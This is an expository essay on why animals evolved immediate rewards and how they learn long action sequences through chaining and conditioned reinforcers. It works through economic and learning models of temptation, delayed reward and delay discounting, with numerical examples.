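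Now suppose accepting carries a reward *y*. When the animal is indifferent, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 − *y*, so it averages (1 − *y*)/2. The best reward makes this average equal to *q*, which is 1/3, so *y* = 1/3.

Samuelson and Swinkels don't give the chances of success, but the assumptions determine them. Without a reward, the animal accepts with probability *p*, so its chance of success is *p*² + (1 − *p*)/3, which averages 1/2 over all values of *p*. The same kind of calculation gives the other figures in the table.

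| What the animal wants | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Only success | 0.500 |
| Success, plus a reward of 1/3 for accepting | 0.525 |
| Success, plus a reward of 2/3 for accepting | 0.512 |
| Success, plus a reward of 1 for accepting | 0.500 |
| Only to accept | 0.500 |
| Only success, and it knows that *q* is 1/3 | 0.556 |

A stronger immediate reward is better only up to a point. The best reward raises the chance of success by 2/81, which is 4/9 of what full understanding would add. Doubling that reward halves the gain. If the reward is as large as the value of success, the animal accepts every option, however bad, and the gain disappears.

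The table also includes an animal that wants only to accept. It does no better than one that wants only success, and worse than one that wants both in the right proportion. These results depend on how often refusing succeeds. If it succeeded only one time in ten, an animal that wanted only success would succeed 38% of the time, and one that wanted only to accept, 50%. Wanting both in the best proportion would raise that 50% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In this model, then, an immediate reward can replace concern for the result with almost no loss of success if the act is nearly always right and the animal's doubts about it are worthless.

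Selection might instead give the animal a better rule for interpreting its signals. In this example, some rules would make the best reward for an act zero, but each does so for only one value of *q*. If the animal must use one rule across many situations with different values of *q*, rewards for acts will be useful in almost all of them.

### Temptation

Most people find a steak easier to resist in the freezer than on the grill. Samuelson and Swinkels explain this by comparing how a hunter decides whether to set out with how he decides whether to eat a steak in front of him. If he thinks the hunt is too dangerous, he may well be right, because migration routes and hunting methods change quickly and he can observe the changes. If he thinks food is plentiful enough to leave the steak, he is more likely to be wrong, because even a long run of good years doesn't rule out famine next year.

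A single reward for eating steak can't suit both decisions. A large reward would make him go on dangerous hunts, and a small one would let him turn down food he should eat. The model therefore adds a utility, *z*, for refusing something he can see or smell. If *z* is negative, leaving the steak makes him feel worse, but staying at home doesn't, since there is no steak there to refuse. His incentive to accept is *y* when he considers the hunt and *y* − *z* when the steak is in front of him.

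In one of their numerical examples, refusing always succeeds half the time, and the hunter again has only a random signal about it. Accepting succeeds 9/16 of the time on average in both settings, but the chance ranges from 1/8 to 1 for the hunt and only from 3/8 to 3/4 for the steak in front of him. What he knows about this particular hunt is therefore more useful than what he knows about this particular steak. The best push is 1/8 for the hunt and 3/8 for the steak. A reward of 1/8 for eating and a penalty of 1/4 for refusing a visible steak produce both.

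We feel that penalty as temptation. Many people would rather have no cashews on the table than eat them, but would rather eat them than sit looking at them without eating any. Similarly, a dieter who is certain she would refuse a steak may still avoid a steakhouse, because refusing would be unpleasant. Overvaluing the present needn't explain her choice, since she would have refused anyway.

Temptation can thus be a by-product of useful rewards, even in the environment where they evolved. The rewards that help the hunter succeed can sometimes make him miserable. But the model doesn't imply that every nearby pleasure is tempting. Samuelson and Swinkels also construct a case in which the agent has less useful information about the visible option but needs no push towards it. They expect that our information is usually worse about things within reach, but they don't measure whether it is.

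They explain some fears in a similar way. Suppose each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise has no noticeable effect. Eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes people ill. The mushroom is more dangerous per exposure, but someone who wrongly thinks it is safe will probably fall ill, survive and stop eating it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe may keep crossing it, and their chance of surviving 1,000 crossings is only about 37%. A fear of snakes that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful than an equally persistent fear of mushrooms.

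### Learning from too few births

The animal in this model makes one decision and learns nothing from it. An animal that could try different foods and count its young might seem to need no taste for food, because it could learn which foods helped it reproduce.

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, the economist Arthur Robson (2001) studied an individual who repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. Each payoff is an amount of consumption, and each amount leads to offspring at a certain expected rate. If the individual values consumption according to that rate, a simple rule of thumb leads to the best outcome without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, Robson proved that any rule that works best for every possible pair of options must in effect assign consumption these values.

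Robson's survey *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) explains why an individual shouldn't simply count its offspring to judge which behaviour works. One parent has too few offspring for the count to be reliable, while an evolved taste in effect reflects the experience of a great many ancestors.

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives a small example. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. Suppose an individual tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie. It will end up with B, the worse option, one time in three. An individual born preferring A never makes this mistake.

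More trials improve the choice only slowly. After five trials of each option, the individual would still choose B about 14% of the time, and by then it would have had 15 offspring on average. The effect of these errors also compounds over generations. Ignoring the trials themselves, individuals who learn from one birth of each kind average 14/9 offspring, against 5/3 for those who prefer A from birth. Other things being equal, the ratio of learners to those born preferring A would halve about every ten generations.

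An animal has many more chances to learn from finding food than from giving birth. Robson cites a 1978 experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of yielding food. The birds gave up some immediate food to find out which option was better, and their total came within 5% of the theoretical maximum. Animals can therefore learn well from frequent rewards. They can learn this way only if they find food rewarding, which Robson attributes to natural selection.

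### What selection "knows" and what the individual sees

An animal can see where fruit is today, but not how eating fruit affected its ancestors. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, model how an inherited taste could combine these two kinds of information. They describe nature as "knowing" what has been true for long enough to shape inherited tastes, such as that fatty food provides energy, while the individual knows local conditions, such as the position and strength of the prey.

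They consider two simpler arrangements and think neither is realistic. In the first, the individual is born knowing everything that past selection could teach, so it needs to care only about offspring. In the second, it inherits a separate instruction for every possible set of local conditions, so it needs no judgement, but the list of instructions would be immense. In the arrangement they favour, the individual inherits a utility equal to offspring plus an extra reward that depends on the act, and uses its own information to get as much utility as it can.

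Suppose the individual must decide how much of some food to gather, and it loses fitness in proportion to the square of its error. The estimate from past selection is 10 units, and the estimate from the individual's own observations is 6. If the first estimate is three times as precise as the second, the best combined estimate is (3 × 10 + 6)/4, or 9 units. The individual will choose 9 if it inherits a penalty equal to three times the square of its departure from 10, even if it doesn't know the reason for the penalty.

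In general, the penalty has a weight of λ/(1 − λ), where λ is the share of the total precision that comes from past selection. If past selection provides no useful information, the weight is zero and the individual cares only about offspring. As the individual's own information becomes worthless, the weight grows without limit, until only the taste matters. In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) conclude that the strength of a preference for something depends on how ignorant the individual is of its significance. They use this to help explain falling birth rates.

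Rayo and Robson illustrate the point with a hiker on Baffin Island who worries more about polar bears than about rivers. A river is less dangerous than a bear per encounter, but she meets so many rivers that they pose the greater danger overall. Inherited fear is still more useful with bears, because she rarely has a good reason to approach one, whereas she often has good reason to cross a river and can judge the crossing for herself.

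Rayo and Robson's result is more favourable to immediate rewards than Samuelson and Swinkels' worked example. In Rayo and Robson's model, the right reward leads the individual to the best choice that all the available information allows, while in the worked example the reward made up less than half of the shortfall. The results differ because Rayo and Robson's individual draws the correct conclusions from what it observes and lacks only the inherited information, whereas Samuelson and Swinkels' animal misreads its own signals. Real animals presumably lack some inherited information and also misread signals. In both models, though, the individual still cares about success or offspring, and the reward for the act adds to that concern.

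### Do more useful acts carry larger rewards?

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, agree that rewards fill gaps in an animal's predictions, but they object to what they take to be a further claim, that rewards are unrelated to how much acts contribute to fitness. Animals might systematically underrate the benefits of good acts and the harm of bad ones. Correcting those errors would make good acts attractive and bad acts unpleasant, as most people would expect.

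This is right, but Samuelson and Swinkels themselves say that an act with a large expected benefit will tend to have a large reward. They deny only that the size of the benefit fully determines the size of the reward.

Korb and Brumley, like Yudkowsky, think that rewards came before reasoning, so rewards at first had to guide behaviour alone. Robson assumes the same order and points out that reward centres lie in evolutionarily ancient parts of the brain, while the frontal lobes, which are involved in reasoned decisions, expanded more recently in humans.

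Korb and Brumley ran a simulation in which animals on a grid inherited a reward for one act and estimates of their chances. Larger rewards evolved when rewards could change from the start but estimates could change only later or never. But *p* and *q* stayed the same throughout each run, which is the case Samuelson and Swinkels set aside as trivial. In that case, any reward is sufficient if it makes animals always choose the better act. This probably explains why rewards averaging about 0.74 evolved even in animals that needed no reward because their estimates were accurate from the start and stayed fixed.

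### Selection as a designer

All these models derive the best rewards and assume that selection has arrived at them. Rayo and Robson acknowledge that they let nature choose the utility function directly rather than model the process of evolution. Samuelson and Swinkels come closer to describing a process. In their model, the chances of success rise steadily as *y* approaches its best value, so a series of small mutations, each making the animal like steak a little more or a little less, could reach that value.

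Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, state that this approach requires offspring to inherit utility functions, mutations to supply enough variety, and the success of one type to be independent of how common the other types are. The last condition will often fail for mating and status, where an individual's success depends partly on what its rivals do. The peacock's tail, which Laland and colleagues used against Mayr's scheme, is an example.

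Even without rivals, selection may not find the best design. *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) cites the philosopher Samir Okasha's argument that natural selection doesn't generally tend to optimise fitness, so claims of good design need empirical support. The models offer plausible explanations for tastes we already knew about, but they don't measure the quantities needed to test those explanations. For example, to check whether a taste for fat is the right strength, we would need to know how ancestral eaters misjudged fat when they were undecided about eating it, and we have no record of that.

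Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, criticises Robson more broadly, arguing that Robson's evolutionary scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other work on evolution and that taking those ideas seriously gives a different picture of human behaviour.

Animals may have immediate rewards for another reason. Spurrett argues that preferences evolved to help animals choose efficiently among acts with many kinds of drawbacks and benefits. A thirsty animal near a waterhole may have to weigh water against the risk from a predator, and against food and rest elsewhere. Representing the value of each option helps it choose. If this is right, a taste for food could be useful even to an animal that made no systematic mistakes about what food does, so the taste alone wouldn't show that such mistakes had shaped it.

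### One choice is not a sequence

In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, an animal makes one decision in its life, and in Rayo and Robson's, an individual also chooses only once. In Robson's model, the individual chooses many times, but each choice is useful by itself, so none matters only because it makes a later one possible.

In Robson and Samuelson's model, an agent makes an initial choice that affects how it should act later. They assume that rewards can't exceed a certain size and that the agent can't tell very similar rewards apart. It will therefore choose most accurately if its feelings respond most strongly to differences among the outcomes it is likely to face. Once the agent has seen how its first choice turned out, the likely outcomes change, and so does what it takes to satisfy the agent.

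The agent therefore often feels more or less satisfied later than it expected when it made the first choice. Robson and Samuelson suggest that this explains why people expect to be much happier in California, while those who live there are no happier than anyone else. In their model, the agent can still make the best choice both times, but only by being wrong about its future feelings. However, the reward for the first choice depends on total fitness over both periods. The agent must foresee how its first choice will affect that total, or learn it from experience, so the model doesn't show that separate rewards for each step would have been enough.

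For longer sequences, Robson offers an analogy with the chess computer Deep Blue. It could examine every combination of moves only a little way ahead, so it had to score the positions it reached. The score for each piece might come from a statistical analysis of many complete games. An appetite might similarly give value to situations from which ancestors often went on to reproduce. This is plausible but not proven. Deep Blue also searched several moves ahead, and such scores apply to positions like those in the games used to calculate them.

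None of these models can show that a series of immediate rewards would get an animal through a long task. In the model of a single choice, *p* includes everything that must happen between the meal and the young. *p* is lower if the animal would later fail to take a necessary step, but the model doesn't represent that step or anything that could make the animal take it.

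## How can a long sequence be learned when only its last step pays?

A hamster inherits a trigger for each step of storing corn, so it doesn't have to discover the sequence. Other animals do have to discover theirs, and a young chimpanzee learning to open a nut with two stones gets nothing to eat until the last of several steps.

Suppose an animal has *n* possible acts and must perform *l* of them in the right order to reach food. There are *n*^*l* possible sequences. With ten acts and five steps there are 100,000, so an animal that picks acts at random will need 100,000 attempts on average to reach the food once. If each correct act were rewarded at once and the animal then stuck to it, the animal would find each step after about ten tries and all five after about 50. An animal that never repeated a failure would need roughly half as many tries in either case, so immediate rewards would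 still reduce the number of tries by about the same factor.

Each added step widens the gap between rewarding only the last act and rewarding every correct one. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, repeat a calculation by Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind (2023) that an animal with ten possible acts would need 10 billion attempts to find a sequence of ten if only the last act were rewarded. If each correct act brought a reward at once, as in the example above, it would need only about 100. When *r* different sequences lead to food, the expected number of attempts falls to *n*^*l*/*r*, where *n* is the number of possible acts and *l* is the length of the sequence. Even with a thousand such sequences, the animal would still need ten million attempts.

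### Why delay makes learning harder

An animal that performs the right sequence by chance may learn little from it, because the reward comes some time after most of the acts that produced it. In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, rats learned to press a lever that delivered a reward immediately, after 10 seconds or after 20 seconds. Among rats without brain damage, those with longer delays were pressing significantly less by the sixth session. *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* reports the same pattern. Damage to the hippocampus reduced the effect of the delay, and damage to the nucleus accumbens core increased it, so the harm doesn't depend only on the length of the delay.

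*Origins of altered reinforcement effects in ADHD* explains the harm from delayed reward as a problem of assigning credit. A reward strengthens whatever the animal is doing when the reward arrives. If a rat pressed a lever ten seconds ago but is now grooming, the food strengthens grooming. People can bridge longer gaps by reminding themselves of a rule, such as that doing their homework last time earned them a smile from the teacher.

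Researchers can measure how quickly this credit fades. *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients* estimates how likely rats were to repeat an act they had performed a time *t* before a reward, and fits the results with the curve

influence = *c*e^(−λ*t*) + *b*.

*b* is the chance that the rat would have repeated the act without the reward, *c* is the extra influence of an immediate reward, and λ sets how fast that influence fades. Each second of delay removes the same fraction of what is left. The first act of a long sequence therefore gets the least credit, although it is as necessary as the last.

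A delay can also mean fewer rewards per hour, which might itself discourage an animal. *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement* controlled for this by matching the rate and distribution of rewards between conditions, and found that delay still reduced responding.

A delay can even help if it carries information. In *Delay of reinforcement in instrumental discrimination learning of rats* (1972), rats had to press one lever for one sound and a second lever for another. Delaying the reward for all correct presses, or for a random half of them, slowed their learning, but delaying it for only one of the sounds improved their performance, perhaps because the delay gave them another way to tell the two situations apart.

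Rats can associate a flavour with illness even when the illness follows after an unusually long delay, as Garcia, Ervin and Koelling described in *Learning with prolonged delay of reinforcement* (1966). But *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) notes that rats that experience a flavour and a sound together before falling ill associate only the flavour with the illness. If a shock follows instead, they associate the sound with the shock. Food often makes animals ill and sounds don't, so rats have presumably inherited a readiness to connect flavours with illness. That readiness wouldn't help them work out which of their acts had opened a pine cone.

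### Conditioned reinforcers

According to a thesis by Barnes, psychologists traditionally held that animals can associate two events only if one closely follows the other. When an animal learned over a delay, Grice (1948) and others supposed that the events in between had formed a chain across the gap. Barnes assumed that animals can associate events separated in time. The flavour experiments suggest that they sometimes do, but there is also good evidence for chains.

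The links in such a chain are *conditioned reinforcers*, stimuli that have become rewarding because they preceded a reward. Animal trainers create them on purpose. If a dog repeatedly hears a click just before it gets food, the click becomes rewarding, and the dog will then learn to do things that produce only the click.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner described how conditioned reinforcers can link single acts. In *chaining*, an animal learns a sequence in which the reward for each step is reaching the stimulus that starts the next.

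An experiment by Cronin (1980), which Enquist and colleagues describe, shows how much the intervening stimuli matter. Pigeons could peck a red light, which led to food, or a green one, which didn't. Either peck turned both lights off, and any food came 60 seconds later. One group saw a white light during the wait whichever colour they had pecked, and they went on pecking red and green equally often. A second group waited just as long but saw yellow after pecking red and blue after pecking green. These birds ended up pecking red about 95% of the time.

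When a third group of pigeons pecked red, they saw yellow, then blue, and then got food. When they pecked green, they saw blue, then yellow, and got no food. They chose green, and so missed the food, on about 90% of trials. Blue had become rewarding because it came just before food, and pecking green produced blue at once. A pigeon that remembered the whole minute-long sequence would have had no reason to prefer green.

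### How value moves back from the food

Enquist and colleagues express chaining as a mathematical model in which an animal learns two kinds of value. One is *v*(*S*→*B*), its estimate of the value of performing act *B* when it meets stimulus *S*. The other is *w*(*S*), the value that stimulus *S* has acquired through experience. When the animal meets *S*, performs *B* and then finds itself facing a new stimulus *S′*, it changes both values:

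Δ*v*(*S*→*B*) = *α_v*[*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *v*(*S*→*B*)]

Δ*w*(*S*) = *α_w*[*u*(*S′*) + *w*(*S′*) − *w*(*S*)]

Here Δ means "change in", and *u*(*S′*) is the inborn value of the stimulus the animal has just reached, which is positive for food, negative for injury and slightly negative for anything that only takes time and energy. The learned value of the same stimulus is *w*(*S′*). Together they give the stimulus's total value, and the last term in each bracket is the value the animal expected. The learning rates *α_v* and *α_w* set how much of the difference the animal corrects each time.

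Without *w*(*S′*), the first equation would be a standard learning rule from the 1970s. With that rule, the animal could learn the last act before food but not the earlier acts, because nothing with a positive inborn value immediately follows them.

Suppose a bird approaches a tree, pecks a fruit and licks the opened fruit, which tastes sweet. Sweetness has an inborn value of 100, the other stimuli have no inborn value, and both learning rates are 0.5. The table shows the learned value of each stimulus after a given number of completed sequences, with no failed attempts in between.

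| Times completed | Tree | Fruit | Open fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 50 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 31 | 69 | 94 |
| 5 | 50 | 81 | 97 |
| 10 | 95 | 99 | 99.9 |

The first time, sweetness directly follows only the open fruit, so the open fruit gains half of 100, or 50. The second time, pecking leads to an open fruit worth 50, so the unopened fruit gains half of that, or 25. The tree gains value only the third time. In this example, the value of each act rises in step with the value of the stimulus the bird performs it on, so approaching the tree also becomes attractive only the third time.

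A further equation turns these values into choices. The probability of each act is proportional to e^(*βv*), where *β* sets how strongly the animal favours the acts it values most. If *β* is zero, it chooses at random. Suppose *β* is 0.05 and the bird has ten possible acts, nine of which it values at zero. It licks an open fruit 10% of the time before learning anything, 58% of the time after one reward and 94% of the time once licking is worth 100. With all three acts fully learned, it completes the sequence without a mistake about 84% of the time, and it fails the rest of the time because it still tries other acts.

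The tree attracts the bird because it leads to a fruit the bird already finds attractive, so the bird never has to think about sweetness when it sees the tree. Learning can therefore turn one delayed reward into a series of immediate ones, and natural selection does not have to supply a separate attraction to trees. But these values all start from something that the animal itself experiences and that has inborn value.

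### When chaining finds the best behaviour

If an animal behaves in a fixed way, the true value of a stimulus is the average of everything it will collect afterwards. Writing this true value as *w\**, and the probability that *S′* follows *S* as *P*(*S*,*S′*), we get

*w\**(*S*) = Σ *P*(*S*,*S′*)[*u*(*S′*) + *w\**(*S′*)],

where the sum covers every stimulus that might come next. This is a Bellman equation, the basis of dynamic programming, which biologists use to calculate the best strategy for an animal. The calculation requires complete knowledge of the environment. Enquist and colleagues show that their learning rule approximates it using only what the animal has just encountered, because each experience moves *w*(*S*) towards the value of whatever came next.

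With enough experience, the simulated animal should come close to the best behaviour, but only if it can tell which situation it is in and each act's chances of leading to each result stay the same. The learning rates must be low enough for the animal to average over many experiences. A rate of 0.5, as in the table, would be too high in an uncertain environment, since one empty fruit would halve the value of pecking. The animal must also keep trying other acts while choosing the more valuable ones more often.

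"Best" here means collecting the most inborn value. An animal that meets all these conditions becomes very good at getting sugar, whether or not sugar still benefits it.

Chaining can also teach an animal to give up a small reward for a larger one. In one simulation, an animal could take a reward worth 1 immediately or wait and take one worth 5. It mostly took the small reward at first, but sometimes happened to wait and then take the large one. The stimulus that appeared during the wait gained value and from then on rewarded waiting, though an animal that never happened to wait would not have learned to do so.

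### How the search grows with length

These conditions don't specify how long learning will take. Enquist and colleagues calculate that an animal that always begins at the first step, and returns there after every mistake, needs at least *n*^*l* attempts on average. Even with chaining, the animal must find the food by chance before any value can move back to earlier steps.

The search is much shorter if a mistake doesn't send the animal back to the start. An animal that can keep trying at each step learns the sequence in about *nl*(*l* + 1)/2 acts, or 150 for ten possible acts and five steps. Its first run takes about ten tries at each step, or 50 acts, but only the last correct act gains value. On the next run it knows the last step and needs about 40 acts to find the others, and the remaining runs take about 30, 20 and 10. Most of the original 100,000 attempts therefore came from having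 to start again after every mistake. If one success is enough to learn a step, rewarding only the last step just triples the 50 tries that immediate rewards would require.

Learning is also faster when some attempts begin near the end of the sequence. A squirrel may find a hazelnut with a broken shell and learn to pry it open before it can crack a whole one. Starting even one attempt in ten at a random step greatly shortens learning. If every attempt starts at a random step, learning time grows only as the square of the sequence's length.

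Trainers can teach a long sequence by backward chaining, in which they place the animal just before the last step until it has learned that step, then one step earlier, and so on. The animal has only one new act to learn at a time, so training time grows in proportion to the number of steps. In forward chaining, the trainer first rewards the opening act alone, then requires the first two acts, then three. This adds rewards that are absent from the finished task and can create problems of their own. Results from macaques and pigeons trained this way fit a roughly linear relationship between sequence length and number of attempts, though only five of seven pigeons in one experiment learned a four-step sequence.

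### Nuts and pine cones

Chimpanzees at Bossou, in Guinea, open nuts in five steps. They pick up a nut, place it on an anvil stone, pick up another stone, strike the nut and eat the kernel. Field observers saw young chimpanzees try about 40 acts on nuts and stones, including kicking the stones and trying to eat unopened nuts. With 40 possible acts at each of five steps, there are about 100 million possible sequences.

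Enquist and colleagues simulated a chimpanzee learning to crack nuts. In their model, a mistake sends the chimpanzee back to the beginning only a quarter of the time, and otherwise it can try again from the same step. At the first step it also has a 1% chance of getting an open nut directly, as young chimpanzees sometimes do by stealing from their mothers. The simulated chimpanzee became proficient in about 1,500 attempts.

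The milder mistakes account for much of this improvement. With them, a chimpanzee choosing at random would complete all five steps about once in 140,000 attempts instead of once in 100 million, assuming each act had a 1 in 40 chance of being right and every correct strike worked. Stolen nuts then make an open nut rewarding early on, so the chimpanzee can learn to strike before it has ever completed the sequence.

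At one attempt a day, 1,500 attempts would take about four years, and wild chimpanzees become proficient between the ages of three and a half and five. This match is only loose evidence for the model, because nobody has shown that chimpanzees make one attempt a day, the number of attempts changes with the learning rates, and the model leaves out the motor skill of hitting a nut properly. The simulation is more useful as a warning against mistaking sudden success for a flash of insight. The simulated chimpanzee went from rare successes to regular ones over about 100 attempts, but the values behind the change had been growing all along.

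Experiments with black rats give stronger evidence that the starting point matters. These rats can strip a pine cone scale by scale to get at the seeds. Aisner and Terkel (1992) found that rats given only closed cones hadn't learned to strip them after three months. Some learned when given partly opened cones with exposed seeds. Only young rats raised by mothers who could strip cones learned the whole sequence consistently. Pups raised by foster mothers with the skill learned too, so they hadn't simply inherited it. The pups gathered around the mother and sometimes got a seed, and when older they stole half-opened cones and worked on them alone.

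### Inborn tendencies and other animals

A squirrel can't open nuts at birth, but it tries only a few relevant acts, such as rotating, biting and prying. Having fewer acts to try greatly shortens the search because the reduction multiplies at each step. With five acts instead of ten, the number of possible five-step sequences falls from 100,000 to 3,125.

The same tendencies can get in the way when the task is unfamiliar. The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland taught a raccoon to put a token into a machine in exchange for food. It learned quickly at first, but later held on to the token and gave it up only after much hesitation. Enquist and colleagues reproduced this by giving a simulated raccoon a strong tendency to keep things it has come to value. That tendency is useful to a wild raccoon, since the valuable thing in its paws is usually food. But once the token had gained value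 as a conditioned reinforcer, the raccoon held on to it too, which kept it from its meal.

Other animals can shorten the search without teaching anything. *Social learning through associative processes* (Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2019) describes a young gull that must approach a food truck and take a paper bag to get the chips inside. It doesn't know about trucks, but it tends to approach other gulls, so gulls at the truck draw it there. It then sees the bag and may try taking it. Once bags have led to chips, a bag becomes rewarding in itself, which is enough to keep the gull coming to the truck when no other gulls are there. Without that learned value, the gull would gradually stop approaching the truck when alone.

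In the simulation, other gulls were present at only 20% of the young gull's visits, and it still learned much faster than one that was always alone. The solitary gull learned to take the bag before it learned to approach the truck, as chaining predicts, while the gull with company learned these steps in the opposite order. In simpler simulations of learning to approach a new food, Lind and colleagues found that the effect of company ranged from large to negligible, depending on how much the learner explored and how common experienced animals were. Social learning also needs an animal that already knows where the food is, so the first chimpanzee to crack a nut could not have learned by stealing nuts that others had opened.

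### How much does chaining explain?

Conditioned reinforcement is well established in birds and mammals, and trainers have used it with more than 100 species. Researchers disagree about how much of animals' apparently intelligent behaviour it can explain. Enquist and colleagues think chaining and inborn tendencies together may be enough to explain how most, and perhaps all, non-human animals come to behave optimally.

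In 2025, Lind and Jon-And added that an animal can perform a long sequence while remembering very little of it. A chimpanzee that sees a nut on an anvil needs to know what to do with it, but doesn't need to remember how it got there. They cite an analysis of over 100 experiments suggesting that animals keep fading traces of recent stimuli but no exact record of their order.

Liao and colleagues (2022) had two crows peck brackets on a touchscreen. The crows tended to peck new sets of brackets in a nested order, such as [()], and the researchers concluded that crows could embed one structure inside another, as people do in sentences. Rey and Fagot (2023) found a simpler explanation in the training. Two of the four symbols always had a box around them and always came last, so the crows learned not to begin with those. They also learned which closing bracket followed each opening one, and not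 to peck any symbol twice. That left only one choice for the fourth peck. Other researchers have given similar explanations for claims about tool use, causal reasoning and planning.

Lind helped to develop the model he is defending, and showing that chaining could produce a behaviour doesn't show that it did. A simulation with several adjustable parameters can reproduce many successful behaviours. Mistakes are harder to fit after the fact, as Enquist and colleagues point out, because many mistakes are possible and each mechanism produces different ones. The pigeons' preference for the green light is therefore better evidence for chaining than the chimpanzees' success in learning to crack nuts.

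### When there is no value to pass back

Chaining fails when every choice leads to the same stimulus before the reward. For the pigeons that always saw a white light, food followed the light half the time, so the light became rewarding and reinforced pecking red and green equally. A better memory would have solved the problem, but remembering more also means having more to learn. An animal that distinguishes *n* stimuli and remembers the last two must learn what to do in up to *n*² situations instead of *n*, and it meets each one less often. Clark's nutcrackers, which store food, can remember for months where they have hidden thousands of seeds, yet they forget the colour of a light within about a minute. Their long memory seems to be specialised for hiding places.

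Mating has this kind of gap because neither partner can perceive conception. Even if young were highly rewarding, no distinctive stimulus would link that reward to the matings that produced them.

The other obstacle is a series of steps that an animal hardly ever completes by chance. Easier food can make this worse. Enquist and colleagues imagine a young predator that can catch small prey with a single act or large prey with a long sequence. It succeeds far more often with small prey, so it hunts large prey less and less and gets fewer chances to learn the sequence.

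A stronger reward doesn't solve this problem. In the learning rule, the value of food affects an animal only after the animal has reached the food or something that already led to it. Doubling the seeds in a closed pine cone would not help a rat that has never opened one learn to do so.

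## How far can a strong reward carry behaviour through long and arduous steps?

A black rat that has learned to strip pine cones for their seeds may still leave a cone alone, because the work is tiring and food an animal has to wait for attracts it less than food it can eat now. This decline in a reward's attraction as the wait grows is called *delay discounting*. How far a reward can carry an animal through a long task depends on how steeply that attraction declines and how much effort the steps take.

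### Two discount curves

Economists usually assume that each unit of waiting takes the same fraction off a reward's value. A reward of size *A* after a delay *t* then has a present value of

*V* = *A*δ^*t*,

where δ is the fraction left after one unit of time. This is exponential discounting. Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, explain why an animal might discount in this way. A rival may steal the food, or a predator may turn up before the animal can eat it. If there is a 10% chance of this in each unit of time, a reward of 100 is worth 100 × 0.9^*t* on average, so a δ of 0.9 is exactly right.

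Psychologists prefer a hyperbolic curve,

*V* = *A*/(1 + *kt*),

where *k* sets how steep it is. Stevens (2010), in *Intertemporal Choice*, compares the two for a reward with an immediate value of 1. The exponential curve falls to 0.61 after ten units of time and 0.37 after twenty, losing 39% each time. The hyperbolic curve falls to 0.65 and then 0.48, so it loses 35% in the first ten units and only 26% in the next ten.

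When two rewards both move further away, exponential discounting shrinks their values by the same factor, so an animal's preference between them can't change, but with hyperbolic discounting it can. Suppose *k* is 1 per second and a pigeon can have two pellets now or four pellets in four seconds. Their values are 2 and 0.8, so it takes the two. If both are ten seconds further off, the values are 0.18 and 0.27, and it prefers the four.

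Real pigeons switch from a smaller, sooner reward to a larger, later one when both are further away. In *Preference Reversal* (1981), all the birds at first preferred a smaller reward after a hundredth of a second to a larger one after four seconds. As the experimenters added the same delay to both, every bird changed to the larger reward on most or all trials. Stevens describes pigeons that could choose in advance a route offering only the larger, later reward. Most preferred that route when the smaller reward was far enough away.

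The hyperbolic curve fits data from pigeons, rats and people quite well. But researchers have to estimate *k* from the choices themselves, so, as Stevens and Stephens point out, the curve describes impatience without explaining it.

### Seventeen steps

An invented example shows what discounting does to a long task. Suppose the final reward is 100 and loses 10% of its pull for each step of waiting. Each step costs 2 at the time the animal takes it, and the animal discounts future costs in the same way as the reward. A task of *n* steps is worth starting if

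100 × 0.9^*n* > 2(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(*n*−1)).

The right-hand side adds up to 20(1 − 0.9^*n*).

| Steps | Pull of a reward of 100 | Pull of a reward of 300 | Discounted cost of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.0 | 177.1 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 34.9 | 104.6 | 13.0 |
| 17 | 16.68 | 50.0 | 16.66 |
| 18 | 15.0 | 45.0 | 17.0 |
| 26 | 6.5 | 19.4 | 18.7 |
| 27 | 5.8 | 17.4 | 18.8 |

With a reward of 100, the animal will start a task of 17 steps but refuse one of 18. Tripling the reward to 300 extends the limit by only nine steps, to 26.

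For a reward of *R*, the task is worth starting if

*n* < ln(1 + *R*/20)/ln(1/0.9).

The limit therefore grows with the logarithm of the reward. Once *R* is much larger than 20, each doubling adds between six and seven steps. A 50-step task needs a reward of about 3,900, and a 100-step task needs about 750,000.

The first step is the hardest to motivate, because every completed step brings the reward closer. An animal that starts will therefore also finish, if nothing else changes. With one step to go, it weighs a reward worth 90 against an effort of 2.

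A small reward at each step has a much larger effect than a bigger final reward. An immediate reward of 2 per step cancels the cost of each step, so even a tiny pull from the final reward is enough, and there is no limit on the number of steps. Over 50 steps these rewards total 100, whereas the final reward would have to rise by about 3,800 to have the same effect. A reward of 1 per step, which covers half the cost, extends the limit for a final reward of 100 from 17 steps to 22. The step rewards must be prompt, because a reward of 2 that arrives one step late has a pull of only 1.8 and no longer covers the cost.

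The conditioned reinforcers in a learned chain don't automatically make up for the effort of each step. They get their value from the final reward, so if that value falls by 10% with each step back from the food, a stimulus 17 steps before it carries only about a sixth of the value. A long task that takes effort at every step and offers nothing else the animal likes along the way will still stop motivating it. Something the animal finds rewarding for another reason has to make up for the effort.

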